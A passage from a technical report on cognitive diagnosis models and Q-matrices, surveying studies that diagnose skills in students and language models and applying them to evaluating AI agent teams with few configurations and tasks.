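This is 1/3 when *p* is 0.25 and 1 when *p* is 0.5. The incomplete row exceeds the 0.95 cutoff once about 97 percent of the configurations that can plan can also communicate. With a cutoff of 0.8, 89 percent is enough. A moderate correlation between skills is therefore harmless in principle, but in a small sample the evidence may come from very few teams. If 19 of 40 configurations have both skills, 19 have neither, and the other two have one skill each, the planning row explains about 90 percent of the variance. Only those two teams show that the row is incomplete, and their results could easily be due to luck.

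An evaluator can deliberately create more exceptions. Limiting message length in a strong team should produce configurations that plan well but communicate badly, and giving only the planner a weaker model should produce the reverse. Replacing every agent's model with a better one is much less useful for checking a Q-matrix.

The choice of tasks can also make an error in the Q-matrix hard to detect. Gu and Xu repeated their search through all 121 small Q-matrices with G-DINA, and in one case the true Q-matrix made the model unidentifiable. In that case, only the true Q-matrix and one wrong candidate produced estimates in which additional skills raised the pass rates as required.

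### What experts do with the suggestions

Validation algorithms produce suggestions, and in most studies experts decide which to accept. Le, Nissen and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic*, divided introductory mechanics into 14 skills and assigned them to the questions of three existing physics tests. At least two of three coders labelled each question independently, and all three then resolved their differences. The researchers fitted DINA to the answers of 24,394 students and reviewed every change that the analysis suggested:

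| Test | Entries in the Q-matrix | Suggested changes | Adopted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force Concept Inventory | 203 | 23 | 3 (13%) |
| Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation | 376 | 51 | 7 (14%) |
| Energy and Momentum Conceptual Survey | 175 | 30 | 10 (33%) |
| All three | 754 | 104 | 20 (19%) |

One adopted change involved a question about two balls of different mass that fall the same distance. The coders had assigned it only to free fall. They agreed to add Newton's second law, as the analysis suggested, because a student has to understand why the stronger pull on the heavier ball doesn't make it fall faster.

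Le and colleagues changed only 2.7 percent of all entries, which they see as evidence that the original coding was good. But the three coders who reviewed the suggestions had also done the original coding, and all three had to agree to a change. In an earlier study of the same tests with broader skills, Le and colleagues required only a majority and adopted 13 of 26 suggestions. The adoption rate depends partly on the voting rule and on how the researchers define the skills, so it does not measure how often the algorithm is right.

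A model can also fit the data well but diagnose skills poorly. The energy and momentum survey had the best fit of the three tests, but the estimated accuracy for its three main energy skills was only 0.675 to 0.745. Eight questions require all three skills, and any two of the skills share about 70 percent of their questions, so few answers depend on one energy skill without the others. The momentum skills share far fewer questions, and their estimated accuracy was higher, at 0.82 to 0.92, although their slip rates were similar. A diagnosis could fail in the same way in a team benchmark where nearly every communication task also requires belief tracking, even if the model fit were excellent and every row of the Q-matrix were correct.

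Estimating the whole Q-matrix from data would avoid relying on experts, but two attempts with the same English examination had very different results. The estimate in *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework* (2018) fitted better than the experts' matrix, with an AIC of 85,694 versus 85,813, but the two matched on only 52 of 84 entries. In *Uncovering Latent Structures*, a newer method's estimate matched the experts' matrix on 95.2 percent of entries. That comparison treated one of the three skills as a prerequisite for the other two, which fills that skill's column with ones and makes agreement easier. Larger applications to AI benchmarks also learn the Q-matrix from results, but they use far more models and questions than an evaluator of agent teams is likely to have.

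### Q-matrices written by language models

Language models can draft a Q-matrix much faster than experts, but their errors depend on the prompt. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, an early prompt led models to assign too many misconceptions to physics questions, often just because a question contained a related keyword. A later prompt was meant to prevent this by having the model check whether each misconception could plausibly lead to a wrong answer.

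Omissions were the more common error in Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*. They had four models, including DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 2,000 Q-matrices for 11 fraction problems and four skills. In one method, the model wrote the whole table at once. In the other, it solved each problem step by step and labelled each step with a skill, and the researchers built the table from the labels. They combined 100 repetitions in each condition by majority vote and compared the results with a published expert matrix:

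| | Whole table at once | From labelled steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that match the experts' | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| Problems with every entry matching | 56.4% | 36.4% |
| Entries that changed at least once in 100 repetitions | 24.8% | 40.9% |

The first row looks better than it is because the expert matrix has ones in 32 of its 44 entries, so a table filled entirely with ones would match 72.7 percent of it. In the four step-by-step conditions the researchers examined in detail, 29 of 32 disagreements were omissions. In some cases the model had performed the operation but labelled the step with a different skill.

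Some disagreements may have come from errors in the expert matrix. Two validation methods, the discrimination index and the Hull method, suggested changing three of its 1s to 0s, and the language models had frequently omitted two of those three. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. At two temperature settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the same table all 100 times, but about 9 percent of its entries differed from the experts'.

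The choice of matrix also changed the diagnoses. Under DINA, one of DeepSeek's step-by-step matrices fitted the answers of 536 test-takers about as well as the expert matrix did, but only 64 percent of the test-takers received the same G-DINA profile from both. The fit couldn't be used to tell which profiles were right for the other 36 percent. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim in which regenerating a Q-matrix with the same model and temperature changed many test-takers' profiles. Taking a majority vote across repetitions did not remove the instability.

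Neither the expert matrix nor any of the 2,000 matrices met the three conditions for DINA. Every problem that requires one of the other three skills also requires basic fraction subtraction, so no problem tests any of those skills alone. This is a fault in the set of problems, so better labelling can't fix it.

An evaluator who uses a language model to label agent tasks should therefore generate the Q-matrix many times and have people review the entries that vary. Expert revision seems worthwhile because, in *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, a DeepSeek draft that experts revised fitted the answers of 1,083 English learners better than five other matrices, including one written by experts alone. If entries remain in doubt, the evaluator can repeat the diagnosis with each plausible version of the matrix. A configuration diagnosed as lacking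 communication with every version is a better candidate for repair than one whose diagnosis depends on a single disputed entry.

### Designing a test from a Q-matrix or adding one afterwards

The physics researchers added a Q-matrix to tests that already existed, which psychometricians call *retrofitting*. *Optimizing Large-Scale Mathematical Assessments* (Effatpanah, Kunina-Habenicht and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a national mathematics test in Luxembourg. Researchers defined templates for questions about particular parts of the curriculum, and a program generated questions with specified skills. For example, a question might involve simple addition in a real-life setting. The Q-matrix for eight skills therefore came from the design of the questions.

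Effatpanah and colleagues give two reasons to prefer designing a test for diagnosis over retrofitting a Q-matrix to an existing one. Developers of ordinary tests usually want a reliable total score, so they tend to remove questions that measure something different from the rest, which may be the ones a diagnosis needs. Analysts who retrofit a Q-matrix also have to infer afterwards what each question requires, and their inferences may not match how people solve it. The main argument for retrofitting is that analysts can find out with little effort whether a diagnosis looks promising before anyone writes a new test.

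The researchers checked the Luxembourg matrix with the stepwise Wald method, using the answers of 5,336 third-grade pupils. They rejected most of the suggested changes and found the removals particularly hard to justify. They accepted a few additions, such as adding the skill of handling larger numbers to one question and its equivalents in other test booklets.

Even with a designed test, complete profiles were hard to recover. The estimated accuracy for the full eight-skill profile was 0.605 with G-DINA and 0.683 with the researchers' preferred model, both below the usual minimum of 0.7. Accuracy for individual skills was much higher, at 0.896 to 0.987 in the preferred model. That model assumes that some skills are prerequisites for others, which reduces the possible profiles from 256 to 60. This assumption is not clearly correct, because the same model without prerequisites had an AIC 2,289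 points lower.

The G-DINA result is also doubtful. An additive model fitted the data better than G-DINA, which should be impossible because G-DINA includes the additive model as a special case. The software probably did not find G-DINA's best fit.

The Luxembourg study does not show how much the design improved the diagnosis, because the researchers did not compare the test with a retrofitted one. The physics tests show that retrofitting can work reasonably well. Of 22 skill-test combinations, 19 reached an accuracy of 0.8, usually acceptable for classroom feedback, although nobody had written the questions to measure those skills. But 38 percent of the questions happened to require only one skill, and only the energy skills, which lacked enough separate questions, fell short.

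For an existing agent benchmark, the evaluator should therefore draft the Q-matrix and check it for single-skill tasks and overlapping columns before running any teams. If most rows contain all three skills, as in a collection of tasks like Hall, no fitting method will separate the skills. The evaluator can keep the benchmark but add versions of its tasks with a supplied plan, delivery or fact sheet, so that part of the test is designed to separate the skills.

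The evaluator can also use these versions to settle disputed entries, which is much harder in a school test. Suppose an algorithm suggests that Tour requires belief tracking. The evaluator can run Tour with and without the fact sheet on teams that have planning and communication but lack belief tracking. If the suggestion is right, these teams should pass much more often with the sheet. If their pass rate does not change over many runs, the 1 for belief tracking probably does not belong in Tour's row.

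## What happened when these models were fitted to language models

Researchers have fitted several diagnosis models to single language models, whose answers to thousands of benchmark questions are public. Such a diagnosis can succeed in three ways. The profiles can be *stable*, changing little when the analyst repeats the fitting or uses other questions. They can *predict* answers or scores that weren't used in the fitting. And they can *name the right missing skill*, meaning that repairing that skill would fix the failures. An engineer needs the right name, but profiles that are stable and predict well can still give the wrong one. If an analyst swapped the labels for planning and communication, the profiles would be just as stable and would predict just as well, but the engineer would repair the wrong skill.

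### Learning the Q-matrix from text and answers

The DINA analysis in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* did not start from an expert's Q-matrix. Liu, Xu and Gu began with the answers of 4,491 language models to 1,324 hard competition problems. They removed every model and every problem with an average score below 5 percent, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems. The analysis had six steps:

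1. An embedding model converted each problem and its solution into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the problems into 28 groups of at least ten, with a penalty for mixing the benchmark's seven official topics.
3. Gemini 3 Pro described the skill that the problems in each group had in common, and the researchers checked the descriptions against typical keywords.
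4. The groups became a reference Q-matrix with exactly one skill per problem.
5. The researchers gave each entry of the final Q-matrix a 90 percent prior probability of matching the reference.
6. An algorithm repeatedly drew new values for each model's skills and each Q-matrix entry, one at a time, and updated the slip and guess rates after each round.

In step 6, the algorithm weighs the answers against the reference. With L for the likelihood of all the answers, the log-odds that an entry is 1 are

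ln L(entry = 1) − ln L(entry = 0) ± ln 9

The last term is positive if the reference has a 1 and negative if it has a 0. This prior is weak compared with the evidence from thousands of models. When the algorithm considers adding a skill to a problem's row, the relevant evidence comes from models that have the skills already listed but lack the new one. At this study's average error rates, four or five failures by such models outweigh the prior if no such model passes.

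Liu, Xu and Gu tested the algorithm on simulated data for which they knew the true skills. They replaced a tenth of the reference entries with coin flips, so about 5 percent were wrong. With 30 skills, 1,000 questions and error rates of 0.3, the algorithm recovered 96.6 percent of the Q-matrix rows from 500 models and practically all of them from 3,000. Recovering complete skill profiles was harder:

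| Skills | Questions | Slip and guess rates | Complete profiles recovered, 500 models | Complete profiles recovered, 3,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 97.7% | 97.8% |

Testing six times as many models hardly helped, but doubling the number of questions did. In the second row, about 98 percent of the skill entries were correct, but a 30-entry profile still often contained at least one error.

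The real data were at least as difficult as that row. The average guess rate was 0.15. The paper also gives an average "slipping" value of 0.53, but its symbol stands for the chance of passing with every required skill. Depending on which reading is right, models with all the required skills passed at a rate of 0.47 or 0.53. That is 0.32 or 0.38 above the guess rate, compared with a gap of 0.4 in the harder simulations. Even if DINA describes these models correctly, perhaps four in ten of the 28-skill profiles contain at least one error.

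The slipping values were highest for the problems that models rarely solved, with a correlation of −0.88 between slipping value and solve rate. DINA has no separate measure of difficulty, so it counts many failures on hard problems as slips.

### Three kinds of change to the matrix

After the fitting, Liu, Xu and Gu compared the estimated Q-matrix with the reference and described three patterns:

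| Pattern | Problem | Skill in the reference | Skills after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Add three powers of the imaginary number i | Complex numbers | Complex numbers |
| Augmentation | Find the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola | Range of functions | Range of functions, solving equations |
| Reclassification | Two quadratic equations with real coefficients a and b share a root; find all values of a + b | Complex numbers | Solving equations, range of functions |

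The skill added to the second problem makes sense, because the solution involves solving an equation. The third change is doubtful. Liu, Xu and Gu argue that the problem needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But it has two answers, −1 and 2, and the 2 comes from a case where the shared root is not real. A solver who considered only real roots would miss it, so the algorithm may have removed a skill the problem requires.

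These examples come from 45 problems that the researchers selected to cover all 28 skills. They show what the changes look like but not how often the changes are right.

### A neural model with graded skills

In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues used a larger data set, with 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, several kinds of reasoning, and following instructions such as word limits. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question required. This produced 13,276 different labels, which a clustering algorithm merged into 100 skills.

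The statistical model is a neural relative of DINA. For one language model and one question, it gives

P(correct) = σ( f( a × (θ − d) × q ) )

Here θ is the language model's level in each skill, from 0 to 1, and d is the question's difficulty in each skill. The Q-matrix row q removes the skills that the question doesn't need, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. The function f is a small neural network with no negative weights, so a higher level in any skill never lowers the chance of a correct answer.

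The network learns from the data how skills combine, and Arda and colleagues give two examples of the combinations that appear in the answers:

| Skills that the language model has | Correct answers, book-trading puzzle | Correct answers, writing task in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| Only the first | 33% | 97% |
| Only the second | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

The puzzle requires tracking both events and objects, and roughly follows DINA's "and" rule. In the writing task, models that could keep to a word count did well whether or not they could adapt dialogue to Urdu.

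This flexibility makes a diagnosis harder to interpret. DINA classifies each skill as present or absent, while a level of 0.4 here is meaningful only relative to the difficulty of particular questions. An engineer would still have to decide which level counts as a weakness.

### Stable profiles

Arda and colleagues trained their model five times from different random starting points. The language models' estimated levels on each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. The researchers did the same with IRTNet, a neural model that describes each language model by hundreds of unnamed abilities. Its correlations were about zero, because nothing fixes the order of the abilities. After the researchers rotated one run's abilities to match another's as closely as possible, the correlations were still only 0.10 to 0.43. A fixed Q-matrix evidently makes the profiles much more stable.

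Every run used the same Q-matrix, so the 0.96 does not reflect uncertainty about the labels. In a separate check on 2,470 questions, GPT-4o-mini labelled the same texts twice, and the words in the two sets of labels overlapped by 73 percent. When it was also given the worked solutions for one of the two labellings, the overlap was 37 percent. Arda and colleagues did not refit the profiles with these alternative labels.

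A harder test of stability is to estimate the same skills from different questions. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 41 language models and 35 abilities on three mathematics benchmarks, using a similar neural model. Language models drafted the Q-matrix, and experts checked a tenth of it. For the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in every benchmark, the estimates from two benchmarks had a median rank correlation of 0.66. Abilities with fewer than ten questions in a benchmark gave weak or insignificant results even within that benchmark.

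The median of 0.66 is encouraging, but general ability could account for much of it. A model that is good at all mathematics will get high algebra estimates in both benchmarks, even if the algebra column measures nothing specific to algebra. A more informative test would check whether algebra estimates from one benchmark correlate better with the other benchmark's estimates for algebra than with its estimates for, say, geometry.

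### Prediction with and without named skills

Modeling named skills improves some predictions and worsens others. The table compares *SkillEval* with IRTNet and a standard single-ability item response model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the model predicts | *SkillEval* | Model without named skills |
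|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers to familiar questions (AUC) | 0.817 | 0.862 (single ability) |
| Answers to new questions (AUC) | 0.722 | 0.754 (IRTNet) |
| Scores on new questions, all benchmarks pooled (correlation) | 0.989 | 0.993 (IRTNet) |
| Scores on new mathematics questions (correlation) | 0.977 | 0.852 (IRTNet) |
| Scores on new instruction-following questions (correlation) | 0.966 | 0.718 (IRTNet) |
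| Which language model to use for each new question (share answered correctly) | 65.5% | 63.1% (IRTNet) |

The single-ability model does best on the questions it was fitted to because it learns a separate difficulty for each one, but it can't make predictions for new questions. *SkillEval* and IRTNet estimate a new question's difficulty from its text. IRTNet is better at predicting individual answers because it lets every question depend on all the abilities in the model, while *SkillEval* is better at ranking language models within a benchmark, which is closer to what an evaluator wants. Using *SkillEval* to choose a language model for each question also beat always using the strongest one, which answered 61.6 percent correctly.

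The profiles may contribute little to good predictions of answers. Arda and colleagues tested this with 200 language models left out of training. Before using any of these models' answers, they gave all of them the same average profile, and the AUC within each model averaged 0.68. After 7,618 answers from each model, it averaged 0.69. Nearly all of the predictive accuracy therefore came from estimating which questions are hard, and almost none from identifying a particular model's weaknesses.

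The answers did improve the predictions of benchmark scores, reducing the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points. Just 20 well-chosen questions reduced it to 6.1 points. But after those 20 questions, the estimated skill levels had a correlation of only 0.42 with the estimates based on all the answers, so an evaluator could have a good forecast of a model's scores long before having a reliable profile of its skills.

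Predictions also failed on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When Arda and colleagues trained their model without two of the five benchmarks, its AUC on those two was 0.47. On the instruction-following benchmark, choosing a language model by its profile gave 41.0 percent correct answers, slightly worse than choosing at random. The training data contained no questions for 14 of the 62 skills this benchmark requires.

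The predictions in the other two studies are less informative. Zhang, Gong and colleagues report AUCs from 0.77 to 0.89 for new mathematics questions, compared with 0.50 for predictions from a language model's overall accuracy or from a single-ability model. But they gave every new question the same default difficulty, so the two simpler methods predicted the same chance of success for all questions, which guarantees an AUC of 0.50. A fairer comparison would also give the simpler methods some information about the questions, such as their topic.

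In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 30 language models on 210 accounting questions, three for each of 70 concepts. Their framework, FinCDM, uses matrix factorisation to explain the answers and the Q-matrix with a shared set of hidden skills. It reached 94 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the best alternative, but they measured this on the same answers they had used for fitting. The result shows that FinCDM can reproduce the data, which a flexible model can do by fitting noise.

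### Does the profile name the right skill?

Human judges can check whether each question needs the skills that the Q-matrix lists for it. For *SkillEval*, three engineering graduates judged 780 question-skill pairs, and the majority accepted 83.6 percent of them. They agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.72. But the judges saw only the skills already in the Q-matrix, so they could not report missing ones. Language models that write Q-matrices often leave skills out.

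A cluster's name can be misleading even when its questions belong together. One cluster in *SkillEval*, named "Quadratic Formula", contains 451 questions. One of them is to find the greatest value of (a + b) ÷ a when a and b lie in given ranges, which doesn't require the formula. An engineer who trusted that name might train a model on quadratic equations when its weakness was in inequalities. The researchers gave the clusters more descriptive names before the human check.

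Kuang and colleagues also asked experts to check a diagnosis. FinCDM indicated that Claude 3.5 lacked two accounting concepts, and the model had failed all six questions on them. Five auditing experts, who did not see the original labels, named the main concept in each question and chose the expected one in 28 of 30 judgments. This confirms what the questions are about, but Claude could have failed them for another reason, such as the 64-token limit on every answer, which leaves little room for a calculation.

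Another way to test the names is to ask whether a skill estimate contains anything that ordinary scores don't. In Liu, Xu and Gu's analysis, a language model's average skill level had a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy. They take this as support for the estimates, but it would also be high if every skill simply followed general ability. Arda and colleagues went further. They measured how well a model's level in a skill predicted its accuracy on new questions requiring that skill, after removing what other scores already explained:

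| Scores already taken into account | Remaining correlation | Same, with questions' skill labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | – |

The skill estimates add some information to the benchmark scores, but almost none to the scores on the 38 subtasks. The subtasks are the benchmarks' own categories, such as a type of logic puzzle, so averaging the results by category would have been about as informative as estimating the 100 named skills. Similarly, in a test of agent teams, planning-only, communication-only and belief-only scores might provide most of the information that skill estimates would.

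Jo and Wilson show how the choice of skills can change the diagnosis. They fitted two models to the same answers from seven language models on eight tasks, including movie recommendation and recognising sarcasm. In the cognitive diagnosis model, poor results on movie recommendation could lower only the estimate for social reasoning. The second model, a network of linked skills, also included world knowledge. It attributed many of the same failures to a lack of world knowledge, and its estimates for social reasoning were much higher. An engineer would have trained social reasoning after the first analysis and added factual knowledge after the second.

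Since a language model's errors can be systematic, Jo and Wilson also argue that theories of human ability need changes before anyone applies them to AI. They add a term to each theory for the effects of the wording, the prompt or the settings. For a cognitive diagnosis model and differences in wording, this gives

result = prediction from the skills and the Q-matrix row + effect of the wording + random error

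An analyst can separate the skills from the wording only if the wording effects average to zero over all natural ways of asking the question. Most benchmarks use one wording per question, and the same people usually write all the questions, so the writers' habits can look like a strength or a weakness in the models. Jo and Wilson propose asking each question in several ways.

### Repairing the diagnosed skill

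None of the four applications above repaired a diagnosed skill to test whether the predicted improvement followed. Zhang, Gong and colleagues leave training based on their profiles to future work. Arda and colleagues note that they would need to train individual skills to find out whether one is a prerequisite for another.

Training methods that target weak skills come closer. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that learn from questions they write themselves. According to a DINA analysis of Llama-3-8B, ordinary training of this kind improved some already strong skills, such as answering questions about money, and made weak ones, such as algebra, worse. The paper's method, KITE, uses DINA to find the weak skills and has the model write new questions about them. It then keeps the questions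 to which the model gives differing plausible answers.

KITE raised the average score on four benchmarks from 71.1 to 72.9 percent for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and from 59.5 to 61.5 percent for one with 1.7 billion. An earlier method, *CDS* (2025), finds weaknesses from the accuracy in each skill and from a stronger model's analysis of individual errors. It reached 71.8 and 60.9 percent on the same benchmarks. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the diagnosed skills improved more than the others. KITE also writes and selects questions differently from CDS, which may explain the gain.

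This kind of repair can be done without a diagnosis model. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025), a stronger language model reads the weaker model's answers and identifies the missing skills, such as solving equations, and the researchers then choose training data that targets those skills. A useful test of DINA would therefore compare training on the skills it selects with the same amount of training on skills selected by the stronger model, and on skills selected at random.

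DINA makes specific predictions for such a test. Suppose it finds that a language model cannot solve equations, and the error rates are the averages from Liu, Xu and Gu's study. If training repairs the skill, the predictions are:

| Type of problem | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Requires solving equations, and the model has any other skills needed | 0.15 | About 0.5 |
| Requires solving equations and another skill that the model lacks | 0.15 | 0.15 |
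| Does not require solving equations | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If performance improved equally on all three kinds of problem, the training would have helped in general, and the result would not support the diagnosis. The nearest existing example of selective improvement is Huang and colleagues' planning experiment, in which a computed list of reachable facts helped mainly with questions about those facts. An evaluator can test an agent team this way without training anything, by supplying a plan, delivery or fact sheet in place of the diagnosed skill.

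## Few teams, few tasks and many repeated runs

The largest studies of single language models had thousands of respondents, but an evaluator of agent teams may have only 20 configurations and a dozen tasks. The easiest data to add is usually repeated runs of the same teams on the same tasks. Whether those runs help depends on whether the evaluation is short of runs, teams or tasks.

Having few configurations mainly makes the estimates of slip rates, guess rates and profile shares less precise, because the analyst estimates these from all the configurations together. Suppose Hall has a slip rate of 0.1 and the analyst already knows every profile. With 20 configurations that have all three skills, the standard error of the estimated slip rate is 0.07. With five, it is 0.13, which is larger than the slip rate.

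A shortage of distinct tasks makes each configuration's profile less certain and can make the model unidentifiable, however many configurations there are.

Configurations can also vary too little in their skills. For example, 40 configurations may all run on the same strong base model, with 38 of them able to communicate. Only the other two then provide data for estimating Relay's guess rate. If each attempts Relay once, the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If all 40 can communicate, the results contain no information about that guess rate or about which tasks require communication. Adding a few deliberately weakened configurations would help, but adding another 40 of the same kind would not.

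### Simulated tests with 20 to 5,000 respondents

Sen and Cohen (2021), in *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Diagnostic Classification Models*, simulated 50 to 5,000 respondents taking tests with 12, 24 or 36 tasks and three or five skills. Respondents with all the required skills passed about 85 percent of the time, and those with none passed 25 percent of the time. In the worst DINA condition, the typical error in the guess parameter would turn a true rate of 0.25 into an estimate of 0.15 or 0.38. Samples below 200 gave poor estimates, and they recommend at least 500 respondents.

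Sample size mattered much less for the profiles. With 24 or 36 tasks, the share of correct profiles hardly changed between 50 and 5,000 respondents, and with 12 tasks it levelled off at about 200 respondents. For DINA, the share ranged from 47 to 80 percent across all conditions. On the longer tests, DINA classified respondents better with five skills than with three, which is hard to explain because a longer profile should be harder to get right. The comparison between sample sizes is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

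Paulsen's 2019 thesis simulated even smaller groups, of 25, 50, 150 and 1,000 respondents. According to Sen and Cohen's summary, DINA and two alternatives could still classify respondents in the smallest group. Profiles can be correct even when the estimates are poor, because the analyst only has to find the most probable profile. If the true pass rate is 0.85 and the estimate is 0.7, a pass still counts in favour of the skill.

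Oka and Okada (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts*, simulated groups of 20, 40 and 160. The table shows the share of complete profiles that DINA recovered, averaged over the three group sizes and over tests of four and five skills:

| Tasks | Slip and guess rates | Correct Q-matrix | 20% of Q-matrix entries wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 0.15 | 85.6% | 58.1% |
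| 40 | 0 to 0.15 | 95.0% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 23.4% | 17.7% |
| 40 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 32.5% | 22.5% |

An evaluator with few teams therefore gains most from a correct Q-matrix and tasks that seldom produce lucky passes or careless failures. Slip-rate estimates were nearly useless in the smallest groups. With 20 respondents and 20 accurate tasks, their typical error was 0.19, more than the largest true slip rate. In one condition, 29 of the 100 simulated data sets contained a task that everyone passed or everyone failed, which the standard method cannot handle. Oka and Okada excluded such data sets, so their results describe the easier cases. This problem is likely to be common in agent evaluations, since strong teams may all pass Schedule.

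### Overconfident estimates and prior information

Small samples also make the standard method too sure of its diagnoses. Sorrel, Escudero and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Approaches for Estimating Parameters in Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, compared six methods on simulated data with 30 tasks, five skills, and slip and guess rates of 0.2. With 2,000 respondents, all six recovered about 69 percent of the profiles, as many as an analyst could recover with the true rates. With 100 respondents, they differed:

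| Method | Average error in slip rates | Profiles recovered | Method's own estimate of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EM algorithm | 0.089 | 62.2% | 81.3% |
| EM with an informative prior | 0.044 | 66.0% | 74.6% |
| Bayesian sampling, flat prior | 0.084 | 66.0% | 68.6% |
| Bayesian sampling, informative prior | 0.033 | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Restricted DINA | – | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| Nonparametric classification | – | 69.2% | None |

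The standard algorithm overestimates its accuracy because it uses extreme estimated rates without adjusting them. If three configurations have all the skills for Hall and none of them fails, the algorithm estimates a slip rate of 0. If a new configuration then failed Hall once, the algorithm would rule out the profile with all three skills, however many other tasks the configuration had passed.

A prior prevents this by adding imaginary earlier results to the real ones. With a prior called Beta(β₁, β₂), the estimate becomes

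slip rate = (failures + β₁ − 1) ÷ (configurations with the skills + β₁ + β₂ − 2)

Sorrel and colleagues used a Beta(5, 25) prior, which acts like 28 earlier attempts with four failures. The estimated failure rate is 4 ÷ 31 = 0.13 if none of three configurations fail and only 7 ÷ 31 = 0.23 if all three fail, because the prior outweighs so few results. Their prior was close to the true rate, but an evaluator can't assume that their own prior will be.

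A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, is also a risky default. In Oka and Okada's simulations with 20 respondents and 20 accurate tasks, slip rates estimated with a flat prior were too high by 0.24 on average. The prior has a mean of 0.5, and only a few respondents had all the skills for the harder tasks, so their results didn't lower the estimates enough. For agents, a better basis for the prior is the version of Hall with the plan, delivery and fact sheet all supplied, because its failure rate gives a rough estimate of how often teams slip.

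### One error rate for the whole test

The restricted DINA model reduces the number of parameters instead. Nájera, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *The Restricted DINA Model*, replace all the slip and guess rates with one error rate φ (phi). If *d* of the J results differ from the ideal responses for a profile, then

L(results | profile) = φ^d × (1 − φ)^(J − d)

The number *d* is the *Hamming distance* between the two patterns. If φ is below 0.5, each additional mismatch makes a profile less likely, so the most likely profile is the one with the fewest mismatches, provided the analyst treats all profiles as equally common beforehand. In *nonparametric classification*, the analyst only counts mismatches and picks the closest profile, so the method works for a single configuration.

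In the six-task design, the order of tasks is planning (P), communication (C), belief tracking (B), then the pairs PC, PB and CB. Suppose one configuration has the results 101010, with 1 for a pass, and another has the same results except that it also fails PB:

| Profile (P, C, B) | Ideal results | Mismatches with 101010 | Mismatches with 101000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 000000 | 3 | 2 |
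| (1, 0, 0) | 100000 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 010000 | 4 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 001000 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 110100 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 101010 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 011001 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 111111 | 3 | 4 |

The first configuration exactly matches the "lacks only communication" profile. The second is one error away from each of three profiles. All three lack communication, so the engineer still knows what to repair first, but two also lack another skill. Software that breaks ties at random could therefore recommend an unnecessary repair, so the analyst should ask for the full list of tied profiles.

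Restricted DINA adds probabilities to these counts. With φ = 0.1, the exact match has a probability of 97 percent. For the second configuration, each tied profile has a probability of 32 percent, but there is a 99 percent probability that communication is missing. With φ = 0.2, the probability of the exact match falls to 86 percent and that of missing communication to 94 percent.

Restricted DINA's assumption of one error rate for every task is clearly unrealistic, but the model performed well in simulations with 25 to 200 respondents. In one condition, tasks alternated between a slip rate of about 0.3 with a guess rate of about 0.1, and the reverse. Restricted DINA recovered 56.4 percent of profiles in that condition, compared with 56.9 percent when all the rates were about 0.2. Ordinary DINA recovered profiles about as often, but with small samples its estimated accuracy was 42 percentage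 points too high on average. For restricted DINA, the average error in estimated accuracy was at most 5 points at every level of the conditions that mattered most.

The evidence from real answers is less favourable but hard to interpret. Sorrel and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 from the 536 students who took a fraction test, and compared their profiles with those from the full sample. Agreement was 59 percent for Bayesian sampling with a flat prior, 52 percent for the standard algorithm, 49 percent for restricted DINA and 48 percent for nonparametric classification. But nonparametric classification treats each student separately, so a smaller sample can change its profiles only through random tie-breaking. Its low agreement must therefore come from ties among the 256 possible profiles, or from comparing its profiles with another method's results. The model comparison is clearer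 evidence against a single error rate here, because ordinary DINA had a lower AIC than restricted DINA (9,395 compared with 11,686).

Counting mismatches also needs slip and guess rates below 0.5 to find the right profile as the number of tasks grows. Reprice is on the boundary, because teams with belief tracking but no communication pass it half the time. A more general version of the method replaces the ideal response with a weighted average:

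ideal response = w × (DINA's ideal response) + (1 − w) × (DINO's ideal response)

For those teams, DINA's ideal response is 0 and DINO's is 1. The method estimates the weight from the average result of the configurations it currently assigns to the profile, then reassigns the configurations and repeats. Cui, Liu and Xu (2023) proved in *Consistency Theory of General Nonparametric Classification Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis* that, with enough data, the method recovers the profiles even if the analyst knows none of them in advance. However, it needs several configurations with each profile, so it loses the main advantage of the simpler method.

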